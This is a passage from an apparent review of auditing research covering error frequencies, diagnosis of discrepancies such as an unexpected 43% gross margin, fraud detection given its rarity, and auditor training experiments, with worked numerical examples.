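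Both results come from one study, so changes in audit practice since the 1990s can't explain why they differ. People sorting cards have time to choose a scheme, and they may choose one familiar from their training. Such choices affect response times less. If managers do remember errors by cycle, they may have no trouble with plans organized by cycle. Nelson and colleagues tested auditors with about three years' experience, so it is risky to assume that the managers who plan audits would make the same mistake.

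Planning by cycle helps auditors see risks that differ between cycles, so Nelson and colleagues did not recommend reorganising audits by objective. They suggested training auditors to group errors by cycle at least as readily as by objective, or giving them decision aids. A simple aid would be a table of past error counts, with cycles across the top and objectives down the side. The auditor could divide the count in a cell by the column total when planning a cycle, and by the row total when planning tests for an objective. Auditors could consult the table instead of memorising summary figures, which people may learn badly.

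### Why the findings on experience conflict

Butt and Ashton seem to disagree about the value of experience, perhaps because they tested different things. Butt showed people errors and tested how well they had learned from them. Ashton tested what auditors had already learned from the errors they had met at work. Experience could make auditors better at learning from errors, but they could still know little about real error frequencies because they had seen too few errors.

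The numbers make this plausible. Kreutzfeldt and Wallace's records contain about six misstatements per audit, and Hylas and Ashton's fewer than two, spread across a whole team. Suppose an auditor meets 30 errors over several years, and that wrong-period errors make up 20% of all errors and pricing mistakes 10%. On average, the auditor will meet six wrong-period errors and three pricing mistakes. But if errors arrive at random, about one auditor in five will meet at least as many pricing mistakes as wrong-period errors. These auditors will get the answer wrong even though they learned accurately from their own experience. The problem has probably grown since then, given the lower error rates that Durney and colleagues found after 2002.

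According to Bonner and colleagues, auditors learn about errors from superiors' comments, talk with colleagues about other audits, and training cases, as well as from the errors they find themselves. These sources give them more examples, but the examples may not be typical, because people are more likely to tell a colleague about an unusual error than a routine one, such as a late invoice. That would fit Tubbs's finding that experienced auditors list more unusual errors. It could also leave them able to list more errors but less able to judge which are common.

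Specialising in one industry should help auditors, because they then see more errors from the same kind of company. *Auditor performance variation* (2008) cites *What do industry-specialist auditors know?* (Solomon, Shields and Whittington, 1999) as evidence that specialists gain industry-specific knowledge through training as well as work. The 2008 paper also reports that this knowledge lets them outperform non-specialists on a range of tasks in their industry. An auditor who has spent ten years in one industry may therefore know quite different things from one who has spent ten years learning a little about many.

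Years of service are a crude measure of expertise. Bonner and Lewis tested auditors on several tasks in *Determinants of Auditor Expertise* (1990). The more experienced auditors did better on average, but measures of knowledge and innate ability explained individual differences better than general experience did.

Tubbs suggests that the benefit of experience is often hard to detect because, as in Libby's model, experience improves performance by increasing knowledge. Suppose that experience has a correlation of 0.5 with knowledge, and knowledge has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. If experience helps in no other way, its correlation with performance will be only 0.25. A study of 40 auditors would miss a correlation that small more often than not. Some of the studies that found no benefit from experience may have been too small to detect one.

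In *Auditor expertise and the estimation of dollar error in accounts*, 40 practising auditors rated themselves on 14 characteristics of experts, then estimated the dollar error in accounts for which the researchers had simulated a true figure. Auditors who rated themselves more highly were more confident in their estimates, but no more accurate.

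## Experiments in tracing a discrepancy to its cause

The first sign of a misstatement is often a figure that looks wrong, and the auditor then has to find the cause. Suppose an auditor expects a client to report sales of $1,000,000 and cost of sales of $600,000, a gross margin of 40%, but the books show a margin of 43%. The table gives three possible explanations, using invented figures in thousands of dollars.

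| | Expected | Purchase not recorded | Fictitious sales | Higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,053 | 1,053 |
| Cost of sales | 600 | 570 | 600 | 600 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Receivables | 100 | 100 | 153 | 105 |
| Owed to suppliers | 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 |

In the missing-purchase case, the client counted $30,000 of goods in its closing stock but never recorded buying them. As with the bicycle wholesaler's missing invoice, this makes both cost of sales and the amount owed to suppliers too low, here by $30,000.

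In the case of fictitious sales, someone has invented credit sales. No goods left the warehouse, so cost of sales doesn't change. The invented amount, x, that produces the same margin is:

(400 + x) ÷ (1,000 + x) = 0.43, so x = 30 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 53

Invented customers never pay, so the whole $53,000 stays in receivables. The last column has no misstatement. The client raised its prices by 5.3%, which gives the same sales and costs as the fraud. But real customers pay their bills, so receivables grow only in line with sales.

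The auditor can't distinguish these causes by the margin alone. Before checking receivables and the amount owed to suppliers, the auditor can rank them only by how common they are. Leaving aside the price rise, if the firm meets nine unrecorded purchases for every case of fictitious sales, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a missing purchase.

Now the auditor finds receivables of 153 and a normal balance owed to suppliers. Suppose such figures turn up in 80% of fictitious-sales cases but in only 1% of missing-purchase cases, through some coincidence such as late-paying customers. The new odds are:

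missing purchase : fictitious sales = 9 × 1% : 1 × 80% = 9 : 80

The chance of fictitious sales has risen from 10% to about 90%. Knowing the frequencies gave the auditor a sensible first guess, but the auditor also had to know the patterns to see that this guess was probably wrong.

### Which causes come to mind

The calculation assumes that the auditor has thought of both causes. Psychologists call the ease with which examples come to mind "availability", and Libby (1985) brought the idea to auditing in *Availability and the Generation of Hypotheses in Analytical Review*. A hypothesis here is a possible cause of an unexpected figure. Joseph, Heiman-Hoffman and Moser (1995), in *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance*, report that earlier research showed auditors tend to start with frequent errors.

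That is a reasonable way to start, but Joseph and colleagues expected the first hypothesis to make it harder for an auditor to switch to another. In the margin example, an auditor who has already settled on a missing purchase might explain away the high receivables as slow payment.

Experienced auditors may also search for causes differently. In *Experience and the Ability to Explain Audit Findings*, Libby and Frederick (1990) studied the explanations auditors come up with. Bonner and colleagues cite their work as evidence that experienced auditors, unlike inexperienced ones, use categories such as audit objectives to recall past cases. For example, asking what might be missing from the accounts could remind an auditor of both unrecorded purchases and unrecorded credit notes for returned goods. An auditor who remembers errors only as separate incidents doesn't have a category like this to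 prompt them.

Marchant (1987) tested whether this kind of advantage comes from better general reasoning. According to Bonner, Marchant's doctoral research compared how well experienced and inexperienced auditors could use analogies to explain an unexpected fluctuation, and also gave both groups a general test of analogies. The experienced auditors did better only on the audit task. Bonner accepts that this controls for reasoning ability, but points out that Marchant used only one audit task, so he could not rule out that the experienced auditors were better at all audit work.

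Knowing which errors occur together can also mislead auditors. Frederick and Libby (1986), in *Expertise and Auditors' Judgments of Conjunctive Events*, told auditors about a weakness in a client's internal controls and asked them to judge the probability of each of two errors and of both occurring together. In double-entry bookkeeping, a single mistake usually affects at least two accounts. For example, an unrecorded credit sale understates both sales and receivables.

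Two errors together can't be more probable than either one alone. If 20 in 100 clients with a certain control weakness have understated sales, then at most 20 have understated both sales and receivables. According to Bonner, the experienced auditors judged the pair more probable than either error alone, while the inexperienced auditors judged it more probable than only one of the two. Frederick and Libby had predicted this, because the experienced auditors knew which errors each weakness tends to produce. The results were the same for a different control weakness.

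The more knowledgeable auditors gave the less logical answers. Davis and Solomon mention the study in discussing settings where experts are likely to make poor decisions. But the mistake may do little harm in diagnosis, since an auditor who thinks of the two errors as a pair will at least check both accounts. Some auditors may also have read "an error in sales" as "an error only in sales", which could make their answers sensible.

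### Noticing a pattern and explaining it

An auditor can fail to diagnose the 43% margin by not noticing that the amount owed to suppliers is low, or by noticing everything in the table and still not thinking of a missing purchase. If a test records only the final answer, researchers cannot tell these failures apart, although an auditor who makes the first mistake needs to look more carefully and one who makes the second needs to know more about errors.

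Bedard and Biggs (1991) designed an experiment that could separate the two. They gave 21 auditors a case with a seeded error that had produced a fairly complex pattern of differences between the projected and unaudited figures. The auditors thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow each auditor's reasoning and judge the hypotheses against the known error.

This method may capture less of experts' reasoning than of novices'. Davis and Solomon describe a theory of skill by the psychologist John Anderson, in which practice gradually turns the separate steps of a task into one quick procedure. People who reach that stage become less able to explain what they know. An experienced auditor might go straight from the figures to the missing purchase and say almost nothing on the tape about how they found it.

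Another practical difficulty is that one auditor may not see the whole pattern. If one member of a team checks the supplier accounts while another attends the stock count, each may find something slightly odd that wouldn't worry anyone by itself. Hammersley (2006) studied how well industry specialists interpret such incomplete patterns, in research that began as her 2003 doctoral thesis, *Pattern Identification and Industry-Specialist Auditors*. "Matched" specialists worked on a case from their own industry, and "mismatched" specialists worked on one from another industry. The case contained a seeded misstatement, and auditors saw either all of the clues or only some.

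The matched specialists could fill in a partial pattern to form a fuller picture of the seeded misstatement. They raised their assessment of risk and suggested tests that would efficiently show whether the misstatement was there. The mismatched specialists didn't recognise what the pattern meant, even when they saw all of it. When they saw only part of it, they still raised their assessment of risk, but the tests they suggested weren't focused on the seeded misstatement.

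Auditors in the mismatched group apparently sensed that something was wrong without knowing where to look. In a real audit, that could lead them to do more work overall and still miss the misstatement. Hammersley's comparison is better than one between managers and staff because both groups were specialists. If general ability or seniority explained the result, the mismatched specialists should have performed as well as the matched ones.

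Auditors can also go wrong before diagnosis begins, if a weak test shows no discrepancy. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, had audit seniors estimate a client's interest revenue from its combined loan balance for the year. This method is crude because changes in one kind of loan can hide changes in another. Every case contained a material misstatement, but only some of the seniors got an estimate that differed significantly from the client's figure, while for the rest the two roughly agreed.

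The method was equally weak in both conditions, yet the seniors who found no difference rated its evidence more highly. Both groups then made a better estimate using quarterly balances for each kind of loan, which revealed the misstatement. The seniors who had been reassured by the crude estimate lowered their rating of it to about the level the other group had given from the start. They could recognise a weak test, but seem not to have thought about its weakness while the result was good news. When the researchers asked 68 other auditors which result they would rather see, 56 preferred no significant difference.

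The problem also arises in real audits. Glover and colleagues cite a review of audit files by the Panel on Audit Effectiveness (2000). In about 20% of the areas where auditors had used an analytical procedure as their main test, the procedure was too weak for the assurance they needed.

In a second experiment, Glover and colleagues tested a remedy by asking some participants to describe the weaknesses of the crude method before calculating anything. Auditors who did this gave the method's evidence less weight than auditors who didn't, but the prompt made no difference to the weight that graduate auditing students gave it. The prompt seems to work only for people who already know what makes an estimate precise, so a firm that adds such a question to its forms can't assume it will help beginners.

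### Managers and staff on two tasks

Bonner compared managers with second-year staff on assessing both control risk and analytical procedure risk, because a study with a single task can't separate knowledge from general ability. Moriarity's (1979) study, which found experienced auditors better at predicting bankruptcy, has this limitation. Bonner's experiments cover risk assessment, which comes before diagnosis, but they are the most carefully controlled test of whether task-specific knowledge explains why experienced auditors do better.

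The participants were auditors from two national accounting firms who were attending a training course. Each auditor assessed only one of the two risks. They couldn't consult one another or look anything up.

The first experiment tested whether auditors knew which facts mattered. The participants were 38 staff auditors, who averaged 2.1 years' experience, and 28 managers, who averaged 6.7. Bonner gave them a description of a small manufacturer and a list of 16 factors, half of which were relevant to the risk in question. For control risk, for instance, a relevant factor was whether someone independently checked the numbering of invoices, and an irrelevant one was whether sales were seasonal. For analytical procedure risk, the number of independent sources behind the auditor's expectation was relevant, while the size of a test sample was not. An auditor's score was the number of relevant factors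 they accepted minus the number of irrelevant ones, so the best possible score was 8 and an auditor who accepted everything got 0.

Managers and staff scored about equally well on control risk at both firms. On analytical procedure risk, managers did better than staff at one firm but not at the other. Managers at both firms recognised the relevant factors equally well, but those at the firm where managers did no better than staff also accepted many more irrelevant ones.

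Bonner looked at the two firms' audit manuals for an explanation. The firm whose managers did well had a form for assessing analytical procedure risk, with detailed instructions on which factors to consider. The other firm had no such form and gave less guidance. So the successful managers may have learned as much from their firm's instructions as from their years of audits.

The result is fragile, however. The 28 managers were split between two firms and two tasks, so each group had only about seven. Bonner reports a p-value of 0.047 for the main comparison at the successful firm, but this appears to be one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.09. There was also only marginal evidence (p = 0.069) that the pattern of the managers' advantage across the two tasks differed between the firms.

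The second experiment tested how auditors weighed the facts once they had them. Another 41 staff auditors and 23 managers each rated the risk in 16 short cases on a nine-point scale. Each case described five relevant factors as high or low. For example, a case might have independent data and a detailed forecast but little checking of whether the data were reliable.

These cases have no correct answers, so Bonner measured how far auditors agreed. She used each auditor's ratings to estimate the weight that he or she gave each factor, then compared the auditors in pairs. The method comes from a psychological theory called the lens model, which breaks agreement down as follows:

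r = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

Here r is the correlation between two auditors' ratings, and G measures how similarly they weigh the factors. R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each auditor applies their own weights. C measures any agreement that the weights don't explain, such as a shared habit of treating two weaknesses as especially serious when they occur together. The last term was usually small, so two auditors mostly agreed if they used similar weights and applied them consistently.

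| Average for each group | Agreement on ratings (r) | Agreement on weights (G) | Consistency (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, analytical procedure risk | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Staff, analytical procedure risk | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Managers, control risk | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Staff, control risk | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Staff auditors hardly agreed with one another about what mattered in assessing analytical procedure risk, but each seems to have applied their own theory fairly consistently. The gap between managers and staff in agreement on weights was 0.54 for analytical procedure risk and 0.27 for control risk. Bonner expected the gap to be larger for analytical procedure risk if managers had a bigger knowledge advantage in that task.

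Managers also agreed more than staff on control risk, although the staff had training and practice in it. The results are therefore less clear-cut than Bonner's summary that task-specific knowledge helped managers only with analytical procedure risk. She had allowed for this possibility, since managers had reviewed more assessments of control risk and might have had more training. General ability could also explain some of the gap.

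Analytical procedure risk may also be harder to assess, and ability may make more difference on harder tasks. Scores for it were lower overall in the first experiment. But managers agreed on its weights as well as they did on those for control risk, so it can't have been much harder for people who had learned it.

The reported p-value of 0.010 for the difference between the tasks is too low, because Bonner's test treated pairs of auditors as independent. She compared every pair within each group, which turned 64 people into 521 pairs, so one staff auditor with unusual views would lower the agreement in about 20 of them. The difference is still large enough to take seriously.

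Agreement is also different from accuracy. Bonner cites research by Alison Ashton that found the two closely related in two accounting studies, but managers who have attended the same courses could all make the same mistake.

In her dissertation, Bonner asked auditors to rank the relevant factors by importance. Managers agreed with one another on the rankings no more than staff did, although they agreed much more when rating cases. She notes that people often can't state the weights they use. A manager who is good at assessing risk may therefore explain it poorly to a trainee.

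Bonner also suggests why two years of audit work had taught the staff so little about analytical procedures. More senior auditors usually think of the possible causes of an odd figure, and the staff may only collect the evidence. The staff might then never hear whether there was an error or which clue mattered.

Bonner and Lewis widened the comparison to several audit tasks and measured knowledge and ability directly, rather than inferring them from rank. These measures explained performance better than general experience did, but the finding needs some caution because several measures together usually fit the data better than one. The study also compared auditors at one point in time, so it couldn't show whether an auditor who gained the knowledge would improve. In a published discussion of the paper, Garry Marchant suggested treating performance as an output and working out which inputs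 produce it and how those inputs are related. For example, knowledge might matter a lot in one task and little in another, or only to people with enough ability to use it.

### What a seeded error leaves out

Researchers who seed a case with an error know the correct answer, which auditors rarely learn in practice. Seeding also changes the task, because an auditor who suspects everything will do very well if every case contains an error.

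An experiment in which every case has a seeded error can't show the trade-off between finding misstatements and raising false alarms. Suppose one auditor raises an alarm in 95% of cases with a misstatement and 60% of cases without one, while another does so in 80% and 10%. The first auditor would score higher in such an experiment. But if each examined 1,000 odd figures from real audits, 50 of which came from misstatements, the first would find about 48 of the 50 and raise 570 false alarms, while the second would find 40 and raise 95. Whether the extra eight are worth 475 more investigations depends on what a missed misstatement costs. Bonner's test of relevant factors was fairer in this respect than a test without clean cases, because it penalised auditors for accepting irrelevant factors.

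Auditors in an experiment may also guess that the researchers have hidden something. Glover and colleagues note that auditors normally expect no material misstatement, because they rarely find one. An experiment may therefore show how well auditors diagnose discrepancies when they are on the alert, which is probably better than they do in an ordinary audit.

The time and setting can make the task harder than real work, though. Bonner's first experiment took about 10 minutes and her second about 30, and participants could not use a manual. In an audit, a manager who forgot which factors to consider could look at the firm's form, and a staff auditor could ask a senior. Such experiments measure what individuals know, but a team may do better than its members would alone.

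Most of these tasks also leave out the client. In the margin example, a finance director might confidently say that prices went up in March. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) gave auditors financial statements containing an intentional error that the client had used to manipulate its profit. He examined whether the auditors' chances of finding it were affected by client statements meant to divert them or by other errors meant to distract them. Auditors who are good at diagnosing innocent errors may not do as well when someone is trying to mislead them.

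### Whether bookkeeping knowledge helps

Auditors presumably need to understand bookkeeping to trace a discrepancy. Someone who knows how a purchase enters the books can infer that omitting it will lower both cost of sales and the amount owed to suppliers, even if they have never seen that error before. Someone without that knowledge would have to memorise the pattern, and would not know how to trace an unfamiliar error.

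But this is an argument for understanding how the books work, which people can learn in a classroom without having kept books themselves. Research on the transfer of skills gives some reason to expect that practice at bookkeeping would help a little. Davis and Solomon describe an experiment by Singley and Anderson in which practice on one word processor saved people 60% to 90% of the work of learning another, depending on how similar the two programs were. Bookkeeping and diagnosis are much less alike, because a bookkeeper works from a known transaction to the entries, while an auditor works from a strange total back to a transaction that may never have been recorded.

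The experiments suggest that knowing bookkeeping isn't enough to trace a discrepancy to its cause. Glover's graduate students had studied accounting, but asking them about the weaknesses of a crude estimate didn't help them. Bonner's staff auditors had much the same university training as the managers, but still disagreed about which facts matter in analytical procedures. Hammersley's mismatched specialists were working auditors, but they missed a pattern that specialists in the relevant industry could recognise from a few clues.

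These experiments don't show whether bookkeeping knowledge is necessary, because they didn't include people who lacked it or compare auditors who had once prepared accounts with auditors who never had. Vera-Muñoz, Kinney and Bonner (2001) came somewhat closer by testing how accountants' experience in broad and specialised fields, and the layout of the task, affect the way they picture a problem. But they studied whether information is relevant to a decision, and their participants weren't looking for misstatements.

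There is better evidence about the effect of doing audit work. Carrasco (2016) had some staff auditors do basic audit tasks before reviewing workpapers, while others only reviewed. Those who did the tasks first found more of the mechanical errors she had planted. This suggests that doing a kind of work helps people check it, at least for routine mistakes. The closest equivalent for accounts would be to have some new auditors keep a company's books for a few months while others spend the same time on audit work. Both groups would then be tested on cases like the 43% margin, including some where the client had simply raised its prices.

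## Fraud, which most auditors rarely meet

In most of the experiments on diagnosis, the researchers planted a misstatement and left it unchanged, whereas in a real fraud someone at the company is working to stop the auditor from finding it. Campa, Quagli and Ramassa, in *The roles and interplay of enforcers and auditors*, note that various definitions of fraud include both deception and intent.

Because people hide fraud, auditors can't rely on the patterns that errors leave. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler's sales director invents some sales in December. He knows that auditors check late sales against shipping records, so he forges the records. If the auditors usually write to the customers with the largest balances, he spreads the invented sales over forty small shops. A clerk who records a sale in the wrong month by mistake doesn't hide it, so the same test will catch that mistake year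 after year. But a test that caught one fraud may miss the next, because the director has seen the auditors use it.

### How many frauds auditors meet

Auditors also get little practice at detecting fraud. Loebbecke, Eining and Willingham (1989) surveyed audit partners about the material irregularities they had met in their careers, and later researchers often cite the survey as evidence that auditors have little direct experience of fraud. Simon (2008) cites it this way in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification of Fraud Risks* and adds that auditors therefore have few chances to learn which combinations of facts reliably point to fraud.

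Two later surveys had similar results. Kapardis (1999), in *Enhancing the auditor's fraud detection ability*, surveyed 108 auditors by post and found that even experienced ones rarely met material irregularities, which she defined to include errors as well as fraud. Hassink, Meuwissen and Bollen (2010), in *Fraud detection, redress and reporting by auditors*, sent a questionnaire to all 1,218 audit partners at the 30 largest Dutch firms and received 296 usable replies. These partners met corporate fraud only incidentally, and the researchers concluded that an individual auditor can hardly build expertise in detecting it.

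Auditors who had found a fraud may have been more willing to answer the surveys, in which case the typical auditor has met even fewer frauds. The surveys also leave out frauds that auditors missed, but an auditor learns little from a fraud that is never discovered.

Fraud specialists encounter suspected fraud far more often than most auditors do. In a 2002 survey described in the Journal of Accountancy, the average certified fraud examiner had worked on more than a hundred cases of alleged fraud, though these could be anything from petty theft to elaborate investment swindles.

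### What a warning sign is worth

Some invented figures show why rarity makes fraud so hard to learn about. Suppose 1% of audited companies are committing fraud. A certain warning sign, such as profits that keep rising while cash runs short, appears in 80% of the fraudulent companies and 10% of the honest ones. In 10,000 audits:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
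| No warning sign | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,070 companies with the warning sign, 80 are fraudulent. The sign is useful because it raises the chance of fraud from 1% to about 7.5%, but more than nine in ten companies that show it are honest.

An auditor who works on ten engagements a year would meet one fraud a decade on average. The auditor would see the warning sign about 11 times in that decade, and about ten of those would be false alarms. More than a third of auditors (0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%) would meet no fraud in that decade, so every warning sign they saw would be a false alarm.

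Auditors who judge themselves by how often they are right will learn the wrong lesson. An auditor who never suspects fraud is right in 99% of these audits but misses every fraud. One who suspects every company with the warning sign is right in only 90%, but catches 80 out of 100 frauds.

In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew, Peecher and colleagues found something that looks like this habit. They gave 31 experienced auditors excerpts of chief executives answering analysts' questions on earnings calls. Some of the companies had committed fraud. The auditors judged those companies less accurately than the honest ones, unless the researchers had told them that signs of cognitive dissonance (discomfort at saying what one doesn't believe) can reveal deception. The researchers attribute this to a "learned tendency to overlook fraud cues", though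 the auditors may have been inclined to believe people before they became auditors. Either way, the instruction was too short to teach them much about fraud, so they probably already knew things they weren't using.

Auditors can look for several signs at once. In the invented example, a second sign that was as informative as the first and independent of it would raise the chance of fraud to about 39%. Real signs are seldom independent, because a company in trouble tends to show several of them whether or not anyone is committing fraud.

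Auditors can also require too many signs before they suspect fraud. Loebbecke and colleagues proposed a model in which fraud requires conditions that allow it, a motive, and a dishonest attitude. Kapardis tested the model on her survey and on 50 major fraud cases from police files in Victoria, Australia. She concluded that fraud could occur when only two of the three were present. An auditor who waits for all three will raise fewer false alarms but miss some frauds.

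Managers can learn the signs too. If they hide the sign in the table so that it appears in only 20% of frauds, only about 2% of the companies that show it will be fraudulent (20 out of 1,010).

### Partners reading real fraud cases

Some auditors are nevertheless good at finding fraud. Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception*, asked 24 partners at international accounting firms to think aloud as they reviewed four cases. The partners didn't know that the cases described real companies that had committed financial fraud. Many failed to detect the manipulations, but a few consistently found them.

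All 24 were partners, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues also doubted that experience of fraud explained it, since any one auditor meets so few frauds. They argued that the successful partners used methods they had learned from deception in everyday life. These methods resemble what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we predict what people will do from what they want and believe.

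In an audit, this starts when a figure differs from what the auditor expected. The auditor then asks whether the difference would help management reach one of its goals, and what management could have done to produce it. Simon gives the example of a company that has sharply raised several customers' credit limits without increasing its allowance for bad debts. Taken alone, the low allowance could be an oversight. But if management badly wants to report another year of rising profits, both decisions help, because looser credit increases sales and the low allowance keeps expenses down. The auditor can now test a specific suspicion, that some of these customers won't pay.

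Johnson and colleagues attribute the failures to "bugs" in the accounting knowledge that partners need for this reasoning. For example, a partner who wrongly believes that the rules allow a certain way of recording sales will see no inconsistency, and so will not ask who benefits.

They tested the theory with a computer program that used the same methods, and it found the frauds in all four cases. When they added each partner's errors to the program, its results matched that partner's in 84 of 96 instances (24 partners times four cases), or 88%.

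That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers took the errors from the same cases they then used to test the altered programs. Using a partner's errors on two cases to predict how the partner would do on the other two would have been a harder test. All four cases involved fraud, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. The program's success shows that this kind of reasoning can find these frauds, but not that the partners learned it in everyday life.

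Research on people who aren't auditors gives some support to the everyday explanation. The experiments in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning* suggest that people decide whether a claim is a lie partly by considering the other person's goals and how likely the claim is to be true. If most people can do this, though, it is odd that so many partners failed. Johnson and colleagues would presumably answer that accounting knowledge held them back.

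Managers can also influence which inconsistencies an auditor notices. *Effects of framing on auditor decisions*, by Johnson, Jamal and Berryman, studied how managers' descriptions of a company can affect auditors' decisions. If the bicycle wholesaler's managers describe it as a fast-growing business, the auditor may see its rising receivables as part of the growth, relying on an expectation that came from the people the auditor is supposed to be checking.

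### Prompting auditors to think about management's goals

The partners in Johnson's study had chosen their own way of reasoning, so the successful ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Simon's experiment deals with this problem. He had less experienced auditors plan an audit of a company where there was a fraud, and prompted some of them to link the warning signs and unusual figures to management's goals.

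Simon distinguishes between red flags and fraud risks. A red flag is a general circumstance that makes fraud more likely, such as a bonus that depends on profit. A fraud risk is a particular way management may be cheating. The bonus gives managers a reason to raise profit, but an auditor can't tell from it whether they are inventing sales or hiding expenses.

The prompted auditors identified more of the risks relevant to the actual fraud, though they didn't list more risks overall. Auditors who identified more relevant risks also chose more tests aimed at the fraud, while those who identified more irrelevant risks chose more irrelevant tests. Simon didn't control how many risks each auditor identified, so this result could partly reflect ability. He also asked some auditors to write down what they expected the company's figures to be, but this didn't make the prompt work better.

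This matters because auditors often notice that the risk of fraud is high and still don't know what to do about it. Simon cites several experiments in which auditors who thought fraud more likely did more testing but didn't choose more effective tests. Hammersley's (2011) review of research on how auditors plan for fraud also found that they had difficulty designing tests to address it. Checking ten more invoices won't help if the director has forged all of them, but an auditor who suspects invented customers could check whether the forty small shops exist.

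Kassem points out in *Beyond the Numbers* that neither the international nor the American standard on fraud gave auditors guidance on evaluating management's motives.

Simon's cases, like Johnson's, all contained a fraud, so he couldn't test whether the prompt also makes auditors suspect honest managers, almost all of whom would like to report higher profits.

### Experience and training

Some researchers have found that experience helps with fraud, even though auditors rarely meet it. Knapp and Knapp (2001) asked managers and seniors to assess the risk of fraud using analytical procedures. The managers did better, and explicit instructions to assess fraud risk also improved performance. Managers may not need to have seen many frauds, because they have seen many honest sets of accounts, which should make it easier to notice one that looks wrong.

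Moyes and Hasan (1996) surveyed 357 auditors for *An empirical analysis of fraud detection likelihood* and found that the likelihood of detecting fraud was related to both the auditor's experience and the organisation's past success in detecting it. The second result suggests that auditors may learn from frauds their colleagues have found. Kapardis, however, concluded that neither experience nor red flags are enough by themselves.

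Tirta and Sholihin (2004), in *The Effects of Experience and Task-Specific Knowledge on Auditors' Performance*, compared experience with training more directly. They studied 64 auditors at Indonesia's state audit board, which had introduced fraud training in 1999. The auditors read about a state-owned company and how it bought goods, then decided which of 16 factors were relevant to the risk of fraud. Their average scores were:

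| | Fraud training | No fraud training |
|---|---|---|
| More than three years' experience | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Less than three years' experience | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The inexperienced auditors with training did slightly better than the experienced ones without it. If Tirta and Sholihin scored the answers as Bonner did in her similar experiment, the inexperienced auditors without training did little better than someone would have by calling every factor relevant.

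Tirta and Sholihin conclude that training matters more than experience, but the difference is small. Training added 1.7 points for experienced auditors and 3.7 for inexperienced ones, an average of 2.7. Experience added 1.2 points for trained auditors and 3.2 for untrained ones, an average of 2.2.

The researchers also didn't decide who received the training, and the audit board may have sent its most promising people. This is more plausible because, among the inexperienced auditors, those with fraud training also did better at assessing control risk, which they had all studied at college. The researchers' explanation is that the fraud course also covered controls. Either way, the auditors were picking relevant factors from a list, which is much easier than finding a hidden fraud.

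Other studies of training have used students. Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor (2011) report that a forensic accounting course improved students' scepticism and their judgments about fraud. In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets*, Chui (2010) tested a much shorter intervention, encouraging some of 85 accounting students to think like auditors and others to think like fraud specialists before they assessed a case. In his account, an auditor asks whether reliable documents support a recorded sale, while a fraud specialist asks whether the sale took place. The forged shipping record might satisfy the auditor but not the fraud specialist. The students with the specialist mindset assessed fraud risk better, and Chui included both high-risk and low-risk cases, so they couldn't do well just by being more suspicious. However, students assessing a written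 case are in a very different situation from auditors facing a dishonest finance director.

### Reasoning, cases or specialists

Researchers disagree about whether thinking like the deceiver can make up for having seen few frauds. Karim Jamal, who worked on the study of the 24 partners, later suggested that if auditors kept missing fraud, fraud specialists might have to examine public companies' accounts instead. An auditor who meets one fraud a decade has far less experience than the average fraud examiner, who has worked on about 100 cases.

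But examiners, unlike auditors doing an ordinary audit, are usually called in when somebody already suspects something. According to Chui, studies had found specialists more sensitive than auditors to warning signs when the risk of fraud was high, but nobody knew whether this held when it was low. Suppose a specialist would suspect 95% of fraudulent companies and 30% of honest ones. In the 10,000 audits above, the specialist would suspect 95 of the 100 fraudulent companies and 2,970 honest ones, so only about 3% of the suspicions would be right.

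Audit firms could instead share the cases they already have. At the invented rate of 1%, a firm with 5,000 clients would have 50 frauds every year. Even if only ten were discovered, its trainers would get as many cases in a year as an auditor would meet in a century. Hassink and colleagues recommend special training and a rule requiring auditors to consult their firm's technical department when they find signs of fraud. They also found that partners often failed to follow important parts of the existing fraud standards, so a firm would have to check that auditors followed the new rule.

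The best evidence for reasoning from management's goals is Simon's experiment, in which a prompt helped auditors with limited experience. This reasoning can't replace accounting knowledge, where Johnson's unsuccessful partners seem to have fallen short. Training on past cases can supply some of that knowledge by showing how managers have recorded false sales or hidden debts. Those schemes will become outdated as managers learn what auditors look for, so trainees also need practice at working out what current managers would gain by cheating and how they might get it past the usual tests.

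## Training experiments on instruction, practice and feedback

Firms can train auditors on past cases by describing the cases in a lecture, asking trainees to diagnose them, or letting trainees try first and then explaining the answers. Researchers have compared such methods in experiments, often assigning people to them at random. Random assignment avoids the differences in ability that complicate comparisons between managers and staff.

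Much of this research relies on the distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowing facts, such as the formula for gross margin. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as working back from a high margin to an unrecorded purchase. A trainee can know the formula, and know that clients sometimes forget to record purchases, but still be unable to work out why a margin is 43% instead of 40%.

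Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) review two theories of how people acquire a skill. In one, beginners find an example of a similar problem, in a textbook or in memory, and adapt its solution, developing general rules only after repeated practice. In the other, they begin with general rules and come to rely on examples as they practice. Trainers can likewise start with rules or with cases.

### Finding the cause of an odd ratio

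Bonner and Walker taught people to use ratios in planning an audit. Stuart (2004) built her problems in the same way and describes the method in *The Impact of Immediate Feedback on Student Performance*. Each problem compared a client's figures for four ratios with the values an auditor would expect, which were the same in every problem. If an error didn't affect a ratio, the client's figure matched the expected one. Otherwise it was higher or lower by a fixed amount, 0.2 for gross margin and 0.6 for the others.

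Stuart chose five errors from a published list of common errors. The table shows how four of them should affect the ratios, assuming that the false sales were on credit and that any recorded with a cost earned the usual margin.

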